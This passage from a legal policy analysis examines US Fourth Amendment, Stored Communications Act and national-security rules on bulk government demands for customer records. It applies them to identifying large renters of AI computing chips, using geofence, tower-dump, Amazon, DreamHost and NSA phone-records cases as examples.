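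Kerr (2026) took the opposite view in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*. Kerr, who teaches law at Stanford and supported the government in *Chatrie*, argued that a geofence warrant is not inherently a general warrant and can be precise enough if it tightly limits time and place. He thought this warrant did so at the first step, but called the legality of the second step "unclear".

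The two sides disagree about what should count as the search. If a computer checks an account and reports nothing, no officer learns anything about its owner. The Fifth Circuit's rule makes a warrant's validity depend partly on how a company has arranged its files, since a company could answer the same request from a database sorted by place without checking most accounts. But Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* gives the rule some support, because he held that the government conducts a search when it makes Google "rummage" through a user's data. He did not say whether the warrant was valid.

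Judging a warrant by what it returns seems better suited to the first, anonymous list, which is narrowed mostly by limits on time and place. Those limits narrow the search much less at the later steps, when officers follow people beyond the circle and ask for their names.

The Fourth Circuit had not ruled on these questions as of early December 2026. In September it was asked to hold the search unconstitutional (Quinlan, *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards*, 2026). A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors also told the court that the warrant was too broad (Quinlan, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*, 2026). By October 20 the court had scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026).

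In the meantime, the Fourth Circuit has protected phone location in another case. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) describes its September ruling that Baltimore police conducted a search when they used a device that imitates a cell tower to find a phone. The ruling helps settle when police need a warrant, but not whether one warrant can cover many people.

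A ruling for Chatrie might not free him, because a majority of the Fourth Circuit's judges had accepted the good-faith exception in his case. The Fifth Circuit also upheld the use of the evidence in *Smith*, though it found the warrant unconstitutional. The rulings therefore matter most for later warrant applications, which a magistrate can refuse before anyone hands over data.

### Every phone on a cell tower

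That happened in Mississippi, where investigators wanted a tower dump, a list of all the phones that connected to a particular cell tower during a set period. Carriers keep these records even for customers who have never turned on a location service. The Court in *Carpenter* had declined to decide whether obtaining a tower dump is a search.

In *United States v. Sealed* (2025), federal prosecutors suspected a violent street gang of crimes at nine locations and asked to search the records of four carriers. They sought the phone numbers and identifiers of devices that had connected to towers covering each location, along with information about all communications made through those towers, for periods of ten minutes to an hour. A magistrate judge in the Southern District of Mississippi relied on *Smith* and refused the request.

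On August 5, 2026, District Judge Carlton Reeves reviewed that refusal and went further, holding that tower-dump warrants are unconstitutional in every case, according to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026). Under that rule, police cannot save an application by narrowing it, even to ten minutes of records.

The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit on September 3, according to Yona, a legal writer for FindLaw. It wants the court to decide whether these requests are searches and, if they are, whether the applications were sufficient. After *Chatrie*, the government will probably have trouble arguing that the requests are not searches, because tower records are the kind of data that *Carpenter* protected and the length of time they cover no longer matters. Even before *Chatrie*, Patti Saris, a federal judge in Massachusetts, had rejected the same argument in a robbery case, though she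 called the issue "a close call".

The second argument may be weaker in the Fifth Circuit, where *Smith* is binding, than elsewhere. A court that accepted Kerr's approach could approve a list covering ten minutes at a single tower and refuse one covering a much longer period.

### Everyone who searched for an address

Police can also use a keyword warrant to ask a search company who looked something up. Two state supreme courts have considered these warrants and disagree about whether the Constitution protects a person's online searches.

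In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Denver police investigating an arson that killed five people had Google search for users who had looked up the house's address in the 15 days before the fire. The Colorado Supreme Court held that people have a privacy interest in their search history under the state constitution, and that copying that history interferes with their possession of it. The court found the warrant precise enough, and it assumed without deciding that the police also needed probable cause about each user. It let prosecutors use the evidence because officers had acted in good faith. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch cited the ruling on possession as a sign that the law often treats digital data as personal property.

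In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), police investigating a rape asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. They learned that someone had looked up her address a few hours beforehand, and the search led them to John Kurtz. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Its lead opinion concluded that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary searches because he had voluntarily given them to Google. A majority of the court did not join all of that reasoning, so the opinion is a weaker precedent than the result suggests.

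*Chatrie* came six months after *Kurtz* and weakens the idea that using Google means giving up privacy, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Searches can be revealing, since people ask about illnesses and crimes they would not mention to anyone. But users want Google to read their searches, because it can't answer them otherwise. Location History users had much less reason to want Google to know where they were. Alito listed search histories among the records whose status the majority had left in doubt.

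Probable cause can be easier to show for a keyword warrant than for a geofence warrant. Looking up a victim's address shortly before an attack is suspicious in itself, while being within 150 meters of a bank and a church gives little reason to suspect someone. This advantage depends on choosing a search that few innocent people would make. A warrant for everyone who had searched for a famous address, or for a common phrase such as "how to pick a lock", would return mostly people with no connection to the crime.

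### Asking for names last

Google developed its three steps with law enforcement officials as geofence requests multiplied. Names come last in this process, whereas in the Coinbase and Kraken cases the IRS got them first. Tax investigators need names early because they have to check whether each person filed a return. Police looking for a robber can use the location data to rule out most people before identifying anyone.

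Withholding names protects people only if the remaining data don't identify them, and a track that starts at one house every morning comes close to doing so. Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025) explains that Judge Nicole Berner of the Fourth Circuit nonetheless thought the first step was not a search, although the later two required a warrant. Kerr urged the Supreme Court not to rely on early-stage anonymity when deciding whether there had been a search. The majority did not adopt Berner's distinction. It held that police conduct a search when they access location data, and it did not exempt data that arrive without names.

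Anonymity can still help show that a search was reasonable if somebody other than the investigators controls whether it moves to the next stage. In Chatrie's case that was Google, which had no duty to protect the 16 users who were never identified. A judge could control this more reliably by writing the criteria for each stage into the warrant or by making officers return for approval before they get names. This would take some time, but the police in Midlothian had waited almost four weeks before applying for the warrant.

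### Customer lists and billing records

The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Draft Article* (2026) summarizes three ways Kerr identifies to read *Chatrie*. It could be a decision about location, about cell phones, or about private information held by any company. Under the first two readings, it adds no protection for an ordinary customer list. Under the third, judges would have to decide what makes a company's records private, and a customer list might still not qualify.

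The government can't win that argument just by labeling the data as business records. Carriers create tower records for their own purposes, and most customers never see them, yet *Carpenter* protects them. But a renter gives a cloud company its name and payment details so that the company can use them, and a list of customers with their monthly spending reveals much less about anyone's private life than two hours of their movements.

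Gorsuch's approach would probably lead to the same answer. A customer can usually edit or delete the files it stores on a rented machine, and keep others out of them, but it can't change the provider's invoices. The files are much more like Chatrie's location diary than the invoices are. A government that wanted to read the files to find out which customers were training a large AI model would probably need a warrant, and a warrant to search every customer's files would raise the dispute over *Smith*.

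Detailed usage logs are harder to classify. Total chip-hours per month (the number of chips a customer rented multiplied by the hours it used them) are essentially a billing figure. A minute-by-minute record of what each machine was doing could reveal a company's research plans, and the customer may not know that the provider keeps it. *Chatrie* also concerned a person's movements, not a business's operations. The government could therefore still argue with some confidence that the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant for a demand limited to names, contact details and billing totals, although a statute may require more.

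## Amazon, DreamHost and the app stores: US rules for cloud customer records

The main federal statute on cloud customers' records is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986. It limits how federal, state and local governments can get records and files from companies that carry communications, such as email providers, and from companies that provide a "remote computing service". The U.S. Code defines that service as offering the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic network. Renting out AI chips is a processing service, so the Act probably covers any compute provider that is open to the public.

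The Act probably does not cover a company that trains AI models in its own data centers, because such a company offers no computing service to the public. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that some AI companies run their own data centers and others have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. If a firm builds a data center for a single AI company, a court could plausibly decide either way on whether the Act applies. Where it does not apply, the government can use whatever subpoena power it has or ask the company for the records.

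### Three levels of protection

The Act sorts information by type and requires more justification for the more revealing types. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*:

1. A subpoena is enough for basic details. These are the customer's name and address, the start date and types of service, session times and durations, network addresses, and the means of payment, including card and bank account numbers.
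2. Other records about a customer need a court order. The government must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.
3. Content, such as emails and stored files, generally needs a warrant.

Under the wording of the Act, the government can use a subpoena or court order instead of a warrant to demand files that a remote computing service stores or processes. It must tell the customer first, though it can sometimes delay the notice. An agency that tried this after *Chatrie*, where the Supreme Court compared location data to a user's own stored documents, would probably face a constitutional challenge.

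The court order requires a criminal investigation, so an agency that only wanted to know who rents the most computing power could not get one. The Act sets no such condition for subpoenas, but it doesn't give any agency the power to issue them. Agencies can use grand jury and trial subpoenas, or those that another statute authorizes, so their access to customers' names depends on powers they already have.

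The Act also has no equivalent of the John Doe procedure. An agency with a suitable subpoena power can apparently demand the names of every customer who fits a description without a judge first finding a reason to suspect the group. The only safeguard aimed at size applies to court orders, which a judge can cancel or narrow if the provider promptly objects that the records are "unusually voluminous" or that complying would be an undue burden. A provider that receives a subpoena has to rely on the looser general rule against excessive or irrelevant demands. Volume is also a poor measure of the intrusion, because a list of 100,000 names is a small file.

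The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) bars companies that serve the public from volunteering customer records to a US government body unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the customer's consent, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and the provider's need to protect its own rights or property. A compute provider that wanted to help the Commerce Department find its largest customers would therefore have to wait for a subpoena or an order. It could give the same records, though not the customers' files, to a private company.

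This bar gives customers limited protection, because a willing provider can comply with a subpoena the day it arrives. The government doesn't have to notify the customers, and they can't sue the provider for obeying. They can sue the government for a willful violation and collect at least $10,000, but only if they find out about it. Since 2018 a provider has also been able to object that disclosing the content of foreign customers' communications would break the law of certain foreign countries, but it can't use this objection to withhold a list of their names.

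### Which records a compute provider holds

Nobody seems to have tested in court how these levels apply to rented AI chips. The wording suggests the following:

| Record | Probable requirement | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card or bank account | Subpoena | Very little |
| Start date and kind of machine rented | Subpoena | "Types of service" may not include the number of chips |
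| Login times and network addresses | Subpoena | The customer's own internet company usually assigns the address it connects from |
| Chip-hours and amounts billed | Court order | An investigator might calculate chip-hours from session lengths |
| Hardware and network traffic logs | Court order | Detailed logs may reveal what the customer was doing |
| Code, training data and trained models | Warrant | The Act's wording allows less if the customer gets notice |

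The list of basic details that Congress made available by subpoena is in one way broader than the orders in the cryptocurrency cases. It includes network addresses, whereas Judge Spero refused to let the IRS obtain the internet addresses that Kraken's customers had logged in from.

Chip-hours are the most useful record for finding the largest renters, but it is unclear whether they are on the list of records available by subpoena. The list includes the types of service a customer uses and how the customer pays, but not how much they use or pay. On that reading, chip-hours and monthly bills need a court order. But the list also includes session times. If a provider logs each rental as a session, an investigator could learn that a customer had an eight-chip machine for 100 hours and calculate that it used 800 chip-hours. Congress added session times in 2001, probably with logins to internet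 services in mind, so a provider would have a good argument against treating rentals as sessions.

A class demand raises another difficulty, because the description of the group also reveals something about its members. Suppose an agency subpoenas only the names of customers who rented more than 750 chips at once. Names are available by subpoena, but the agency would also learn roughly how much computing power each of those customers had rented. The Act doesn't address this. A judge who considered only the records handed over would probably allow the subpoena, while one who considered what the agency learned might require a court order, which is available only in a criminal investigation. The agency could avoid the problem by asking for the names of all the provider's customers, but that would be worse for nearly everyone on the list.

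Heim and colleagues argue that providers' billing information and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used. If a provider already labels its customers' work in this way, a court order could reach those labels, but an order to produce records does not normally require a provider to carry out a new analysis. Learning finer details, such as the type of training data, would require access to the customer's code and data.

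Those files count as content if the provider holds them to store or process them for the customer. So does anything the provider's computers create from them, which should include a trained model. But this part of the Act applies only if the provider isn't authorized to look at the files for other purposes, so it might not cover them if the contract let the provider use customers' files to improve its own products. The Fourth Amendment might still protect them.

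### The buyers of 24,000 used books

The Act's rules do not depend on why someone is on a list. That reason was the main issue when a federal grand jury subpoenaed Amazon in August 2006. The grand jury was investigating Robert D'Angelo, a former city official in Madison, Wisconsin, for tax evasion and fraud. He had sold about 24,000 used books through Amazon's website over four years. The subpoena covered nearly all of Amazon's records on D'Angelo, including the identities of thousands of buyers. Prosecutors did not suspect the buyers of anything; they wanted witnesses who could confirm the sales.

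Amazon handed over most of the records but not the buyers' names, and the prosecutors reduced their request to 120 buyers, 30 for each year. Amazon still refused to name them, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also protects people's right to keep their reading private.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Crocker of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled on the dispute in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena to Amazon.com Dated August 7, 2006* (2007). He trusted that the prosecutors had no interest in the titles. But he thought that rumors of federal agents collecting Amazon's customer lists could frighten people out of buying books online, whether or not the fear was justified. He wrote that the problem would not have arisen if D'Angelo had sold "pottery, bricks or widgets".

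Crocker presumed the subpoena was valid, but once Amazon had shown a legitimate First Amendment concern, the government had to show that it needed the names. Some appeals courts describe this extra requirement as a substantial relationship between the records and the investigation, and others as a compelling interest. Crocker thought the result was the same either way.

After reading a sworn statement, which Amazon did not see, the judge concluded that the government did need to interview some buyers, so he refused to quash the subpoena. But he did not let the government have the names. Instead, Amazon would write to a sample of the buyers, and the government would learn the identities only of those who chose to contact the prosecutors. CBS News reported that he found First Amendment concerns outweighed the subpoena's purpose, which makes the ruling sound more one-sided than it was.

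The prosecutors later withdrew the subpoena, according to the ABA Journal's *Feds Drop Request for Amazon.com Book Buyer Names*. A grand jury indicted D'Angelo in October 2007 for fraud, money laundering and tax evasion, and he pleaded not guilty, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported. This suggests the government did not need Amazon's list.

Crocker's solution, a letter asking for volunteers, works well for finding witnesses, because any honest buyer could confirm a sale and a sample was enough. It would not help find unknown suspects, since a Coinbase customer who had hidden his gains would not have answered such a letter.

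### When reading or speech defines the group

Other demands have defined a group only by what its members read. In 1997 the Drug Enforcement Administration subpoenaed Ronin Publishing for the names and addresses of all Arizona residents who had bought one of its books, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Ronin resisted and the agency gave up. North Carolina's tax department later demanded more than 50 million records of purchases by state residents on Amazon. Amazon went to federal court, where a judge ruled that the First Amendment protects buyers from having to tell the government the expressive content of their purchases.

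The North Carolina case is the closest to the John Doe summonses because a tax agency wanted records on a huge group of customers. It shows that a legitimate tax purpose does not settle the First Amendment question. But a demand limited to amounts would raise a much weaker objection, since a tax collector needs to know what a customer spent but seldom what the book was about.

Under *Miller*'s third-party doctrine, it hardly matters that a list shows which customers dealt with a company, but it matters a great deal in a First Amendment case, because being on the list may reveal a person's opinions, and people may stop reading or speaking to stay off it. The government can still get the names if it shows enough need.

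A list of companies that rented many chips looks much more like a list of widget buyers. The First Amendment would matter more if an agency sought the identities of every customer training a model on political writing, or of the people who had asked a hosted chatbot about a protest.

### Visitors to a protest website

In July 2017, prosecutors investigating a riot during President Trump's inauguration that January served a warrant on DreamHost, a web hosting company. The warrant sought records of disruptj20.org, a site DreamHost hosted that had helped organize protests on inauguration day. DreamHost held the internet addresses of 1.3 million visitors to the site, and the warrant, read broadly, covered them all.

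DreamHost argued that a demand for information on people who had merely visited a website violated the First and Fourth Amendments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan database. On July 28 the government asked a court to make the company comply.

After DreamHost published its objections, the prosecutors narrowed the warrant. Engadget (2017) reported that they dropped the visitors' IP addresses, unpublished drafts, images and error logs. They told the court that they could not have known how much visitor data DreamHost kept, and that they had "no interest" in the 1.3 million addresses (Nonprofit Quarterly). That is believable, and the IRS had much the same experience with Coinbase. But if DreamHost had complied with the original warrant, the government would have had all 1.3 million addresses.

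Chief Judge Robert Morin of the Superior Court in Washington, D.C., upheld the narrowed warrant in August, on the condition that prosecutors tell him which investigators would see the data and how they would search it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the supervision but objected that the government would still seize too much data first and search it afterward.

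Morin's final order in October partly addressed that objection by allowing DreamHost to remove identifying information before handing anything over. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), the government could learn a visitor's identity only after it had concluded, and the court had agreed, that the information was evidence of a crime. Morin wrote that the government could execute its warrant but did "not have the right to rummage" through the site's data to identify people who had done nothing criminal.

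This procedure reveals names last, as Google's geofence procedure does, but a judge controls the final step instead of Google. It suits an investigation in which the records themselves can show a crime, such as a message planning violence. It would work much less well for finding the largest renters of chips, because the agency would want their names from the start.

DreamHost's customer was the site's owner, not the visitors. Compute providers may likewise hold traces of people who are not their customers, such as the users of a chatbot that a company runs on rented chips. A demand that seems to concern a few large customers could reach many more people if it covers network logs.

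### Everyone who installed an app

On September 5, 2019, the Justice Department applied for a court order that would make Apple and Google identify the users of Obsidian 4, an app that controls rifle scopes made by American Technologies Network Corp (ATN). The request covered names, phone numbers, internet addresses and other identifying data for everyone who had installed the app since August 1, 2017, according to Digital Trends. The Android version alone had more than 10,000 downloads. Prosecutors asked a judge for an order, so they were probably using the middle level of the Stored Communications Act.

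Military Times (2019) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was investigating shipments of the scopes to Canada, Hong Kong and the Netherlands without the licenses that US arms export rules require. According to The Washington Times (2019), ATN was not under investigation, and investigators wanted to find out quickly where people were using the app. This is the closest of these cases to a search for the users of exported AI chips, because the goods were legal to own in the United States but restricted abroad, and a technology company knew who was using them.

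The lawyer Tor Ekeland objected that the government would get data on people it had no reason to suspect, and that someone might download an app just for research, according to Michigan's State Appellate Defender Office (SADO, 2019). He was right that installing the app was weak evidence of owning a scope, and weaker evidence of exporting one. Apple and Google had users' internet addresses, so they could probably have narrowed the group by country. A list of people who had used the app in the three countries would have served most of the stated purpose without naming thousands of Americans. It would have missed an exporter who tested the scope at home before shipping it, but that person would be hard to pick out from the full list too.

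Forbes saw the application before the court sealed it. Several outlets reported that the government had already "ordered" the companies to hand over the data. The outcome does not appear to be public.

The Justice Department made a larger demand in 2026, as part of its 2021 lawsuit accusing EZ Lynk of selling a device and app that let truck owners disable emissions controls. To gather evidence, it subpoenaed Apple and Google for information on at least 100,000 people who had downloaded the app, and Amazon and Walmart for the names and addresses of people who had bought the device. Jacobs (2026) says in *DOJ Orders Apple, Google to Hand Over OBDII App User Data* that some drivers undoubtedly use the product to defeat emissions systems. But mechanics also use it to diagnose faults, and fleet managers use it to monitor drivers' electronic logs.

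Government lawyers said they wanted to interview people about how they used EZ Lynk's product. They argued that anyone who had accepted the company's terms no longer had a "cognizable privacy interest" in the information. EZ Lynk answered that deciding whether it sold an illegal device "does not require identifying each person who has used the product", according to Privacy Guides' *DOJ Stopped From Requiring Apple and Google to Hand Over the Data* (2026).

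In June a judge ruled that neither EZ Lynk nor the technology companies had to identify the users, though people who appeared in communications with EZ Lynk might not be protected. The two sides were to discuss whether the government could get data on a smaller group, such as the most active users, according to MacTech's *Judge says EZ Lynk and tech providers such as Apple don't have to provide the DOJ with users' information* (2026). In July EZ Lynk (2026) announced that the lawsuit had been permanently dismissed.

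The government's privacy argument had some merit, given *Miller*. But a judge in a civil lawsuit can also ask whether a demand is proportionate to the needs of the case, and the government did not need 100,000 witnesses. As in the Amazon case, a sample would have been enough. Choosing the most active users, a little like using the $20,000 threshold in the Coinbase summons, would yield people who knew the product well, though a busy repair shop might be more active than a driver who had disabled his emissions controls once.

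### Unmasking one critic at a time

Sometimes the government already knows which account it is interested in and wants the name behind it. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026), Homeland Security investigators sent Reddit and X administrative summonses in early 2026 to identify two anonymous users who had criticized immigration enforcement. One had posted an address along with what the user's lawyer called a sarcastic remark about donating to an officer who had shot a protester.

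Both companies told the users about the summonses, and the users hired lawyers and went to court. The government withdrew the summonses, avoiding a ruling on whether they were lawful. Federal prosecutors then sought the same information with grand jury subpoenas, which are harder to challenge and mostly secret. The Stored Communications Act did not prevent this, because either a summons or a grand jury subpoena is enough to get a name.

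The Reddit summons rested on a customs statute that critics of the summons say has nothing to do with anonymous posts. Homeland Security also served Google with a summons under that statute, after judges had twice rejected warrants for two journalists' YouTube data. Google refused because it saw no evidence of a link to a customs investigation, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Is a 1509 Summons and How Is DHS Using It*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. T-Mobile did give the department six months of phone records for one of the journalists, Georgia Fort. The protection a customer gets at the Act's lowest level therefore depends a good deal on how closely the company reads the subpoena.

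These users were better able to object than most people covered by a class demand, even though the government had singled them out. Each got notice in time and had a specific post to defend. The 1.3 million visitors to the protest site had to depend on DreamHost to object for them, and Obsidian 4's users could learn of the request only because a reporter found the application before the court sealed it.

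A series of demands for single accounts can also work like a class demand. In November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought a class action for four anonymous users, claiming that prosecutors had sent dozens of grand jury subpoenas to social media companies as part of one effort called "Investigation 18". If that is right, the government is identifying a group defined by its opinions, one account at a time, and a judge could not tell from any single subpoena how large the group is. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the ACLU suing to stop grand jury subpoenas* reports that Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal court in Washington has set a hearing for January 6, 2027 on whether to block the subpoenas while the case proceeds.

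## The US phone-records program and the limits on bulk national-security demands

From May 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, collected records of nearly every phone call made or received in the United States. The public found out in June 2013, when The Guardian published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former government contractor. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of all its customers' calls, including local calls, "on an ongoing daily basis". The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government said they didn't include names, though a phone number is usually easy to match to a name.

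The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before then, the FBI could get business records in intelligence cases only if it had specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215, as later amended, let the FBI demand "any tangible things" if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorized terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. An order could cover only things a grand jury could subpoena. Applications went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which Congress created in 1978. The court meets in secret and usually hears only from the government.

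### Collecting first and searching later

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described the program in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015). Phone companies sent their records to the NSA every day, and the agency kept them in one database. Analysts could search it only by starting from a particular phone number, called a seed, for which the NSA had "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a link to a foreign terrorist organization.

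The search returned every number that had been in contact with the seed. The analyst could then find the numbers in contact with those, and do the same once more. If every number had been in contact with 100 others and none overlapped, these three "hops" would reach about a million numbers. In 2014 President Obama cut the hops to two and had a FISC judge, instead of NSA officials, approve each seed. The program needed renewal by the FISC every 90 days, and the court had renewed it 41 times by early 2015.

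Under the phone-records program, the government needed a reason to suspect someone before it searched the records, but not before it collected them. With a John Doe summons, the IRS has to show a judge why it suspects a group before it gets any records.

### How a whole database could be "relevant"

The government argued that relevance had always been a broad standard. Courts enforce a grand jury subpoena unless there is no reasonable possibility that the type of material it seeks will produce relevant information, and they often let investigators collect many records to find the few that matter. Nobody can tell in advance which calls will connect a known terrorist to an unknown accomplice. The government argued that the NSA could find those calls only by searching a full set of past records, so the full set was relevant.

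Every class demand depends on some version of this argument. The IRS could not otherwise find the Coinbase customers who hadn't paid their taxes, so it took the records of thousands who had. The government also had a good precedent from 1987, when a federal appeals court upheld a grand jury subpoena to Western Union. The subpoena covered every money order application for more than $1,000 at the company's main agent in Kansas City over more than two years. Western Union objected that this would expose hundreds of innocent people, and the court answered that grand juries are not necessarily barred from "dragnet" operations.

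A federal trial judge in New York, William Pauley, upheld the phone program in 2013, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. He relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 decision on dialed phone numbers, and stressed the limits on how the NSA could search the records. Eleven days earlier, a judge in Washington had reached the opposite conclusion.

### Why the Second Circuit disagreed

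In May 2015 the Second Circuit reversed Pauley's ruling. Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for the court, accepted that Congress had meant to give the FBI powers like a grand jury's. But he thought a record could be relevant only to a particular inquiry, and the government had not named one. It had listed many terrorist organizations in its applications and declared the phone records relevant to all of them. A federal privacy board had concluded that the government was in effect claiming that "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations".

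Lynch also found support in an exception that barred the FBI from using section 215 for a "threat assessment", a preliminary inquiry that agents can open without any particular facts to justify it. He reasoned that if Congress had ruled out demands at that early stage, it could hardly have allowed the government to stockpile records before any inquiry began.

Lynch thought the Western Union subpoena did not help the government because it covered a finite period and was tied to the facts of an investigation. The phone orders had no end date and covered calls that nobody had made yet. Lynch called the amount of data "staggering", but volume was not his only concern. He noted that his own court had once found a subpoena for an accountant's files too broad, even though they filled only three cabinets, because it set no limits on subject or time.

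He also thought the government's argument had no limit. If all phone records were relevant because some might prove useful later, so were everyone's bank, medical and email records. He reasoned that Congress would have clearly authorized collection that broad if it had wanted to allow it. Nor, in his view, could Congress have implicitly approved the FISC's reading by renewing section 215, because the public and many members of Congress didn't know about that reading.

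The best reply is that almost nobody ever looked at most of these records, so the program may have intruded less on a typical person than the Coinbase summons did. Lynch adopted the privacy board's answer that the statute's relevance requirement limits what the government may acquire, and that rules about searching can't make up for ignoring it. This is a convincing reading of section 215, but it is less helpful for other demands because much of it depends on the words "authorized investigation" and the exception for threat assessments. An agency that can ask questions just to be sure that companies are obeying the law, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Morton Salt*, isn't bound by the same wording.

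The Second Circuit did not decide whether the program violated the Fourth Amendment, though it called the constitutional issues "daunting". It said a considered judgment by Congress would carry weight on that question.

### The specific selection term

The phone companies already held the records and could answer narrower requests, which also weakened the claim that the NSA needed the whole database. A review group that Obama appointed had recommended leaving the data with the companies or another private party.

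Congress largely took this approach in the USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on June 2, 2015, the day after section 215 briefly expired. The Act banned bulk collection under several national-security powers and required the government to build its requests around a "specific selection term". The U.S. Code sets out the definition that applies to pen registers, which are orders for recording the numbers or network addresses that a phone or account connects with. The term must do two things:

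1. It must specifically identify "a person, account, address, or personal device, or any other specific identifier".
2. It must limit the information sought as far as is reasonably practicable, given the purpose of the request.

Some identifiers are too broad to serve as the term. The government can't use a city, state, zip code or area code by itself. It also can't use only the name of a communications company or a remote computing service, unless that company is itself under investigation. "Remote computing service" is a term from the Stored Communications Act, so the exclusion probably applies to any compute provider that is open to the public. The government can still use a provider's name as part of a term, such as a particular customer's account at that provider, and it may combine several terms.

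### What is left of these powers

The phone program's narrower successor let the NSA get call records from phone companies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that the agency stopped using it in August 2019 and deleted what it had collected (ODNI, 2026). The legal authority expired in March 2020.

The Patriot Act version of section 215 expired on March 15, 2020, but the FBI can still use it, with a specific selection term, when the investigation or the offense began before that date. For newer cases, the law went back to its pre-2001 form. The FBI must again have specific facts about the person whose records it wants, and it can get them only from hotels and similar lodgings, physical storage facilities, vehicle rental companies, and transport companies such as airlines. The FISC issued three business-records orders in 2025, and ODNI found no orders since 2020 that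 used the pre-2001 form.

The FBI uses national security letters much more often, sending between about 8,900 and 11,200 a year from 2023 to 2025. These letters are administrative subpoenas for information relevant to a pending national security investigation. They cover four common types of records: phone and electronic communication records, identifying information from credit bureaus, full credit reports, and financial records. They do not authorize bulk collection either.

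### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect communications, including their contents, from people who are not Americans and are believed to be abroad. The FISC approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, but it does not approve individual targets, of whom there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025. The agencies choose the targets and then direct companies to help.

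In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. Cloud providers that serve the public were already covered. The definition in the U.S. Code now also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, except hotels and a few others. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. A data center owner that rents its machines to a single AI company could plausibly be one of them, even though the Stored Communications Act may not cover that owner.

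This authority lapsed on June 12, 2026, when Congress failed to agree on reforms after two short extensions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire, and that companies must still obey them and are legally protected when they do. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate FISC order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

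The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director have asked Congress to renew section 702 before the new Democratic-majority Congress takes over in January, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Opponents want to require a warrant for searching the collected data for Americans' communications. As of November 18, it was undecided whether the annual defense bill would include a renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

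Renewing section 702 would make little difference to a class demand for cloud customers. An agency could use section 702 to read the messages of a foreign company that rents American chips, if it had a foreign intelligence purpose that the FISC had approved. But it would first have to know whom to target, which is what the class demand is meant to find out.

### A request for provider X's largest customers

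Suppose the FBI wanted a list of all customers of provider X, a company that rents AI chips to the public, who had rented more than 750 chips at once. Each of these powers has a different problem:

| Power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Business-records order, newer case | A compute provider is not one of the four kinds of business covered |
| Business-records order, case dating from before March 15, 2020 | The request needs a specific selection term and a particular investigation |
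| Pen register order | It also needs a specific selection term, and it records connections, not rentals |
| National security letter | Chip rentals don't clearly fit any of the four types of records |
| Section 702 | The agency has to choose its own targets, who must be foreigners abroad |

The only real argument is over the old business-records order. If the pen register definition is the guide, provider X's name is not enough, so the question is whether the threshold adds enough. The government could argue that the name and threshold together form an "other specific identifier", and that they easily meet the second half of the definition because a demand covering fewer people would miss some of the largest renters.

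The first half of the request, "more than 750 chips", sorts customers without identifying any of them. If that were enough, the NSA could have asked Verizon for the records of everyone who made more than 100 calls a month. A court would therefore probably reject the request unless provider X was itself under investigation, in which case the bar on using its name would not apply. Even then, the government would have to connect the list of customers to that investigation. A general wish to know who could be training powerful models looks much more like a threat assessment than an investigation.

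This result is a little odd, because the list might contain only 40 companies. The government's three business-records orders in 2025 each concerned a single target, but it collected 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers under them, including those of people who had been in contact with the targets. The selection-term rule stops the government from requesting everyone's records, but it doesn't directly limit how many people's records a permitted request covers.

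The rule also does not govern an ordinary grand jury subpoena. The Western Union subpoena closely resembles the chip request, since it went to one company, set a threshold and covered a fixed period. A prosecutor investigating a suspected crime, such as chip smuggling, might therefore get a list that the FBI could not get with a business-records order. In the Western Union case, though, the appeals court suggested that the trial judge consider whether the government could identify suspicious patterns in advance to reduce the number of irrelevant records it took. For rented chips, that might mean asking only about large customers who had also hidden their ownership or paid through an unrelated company.

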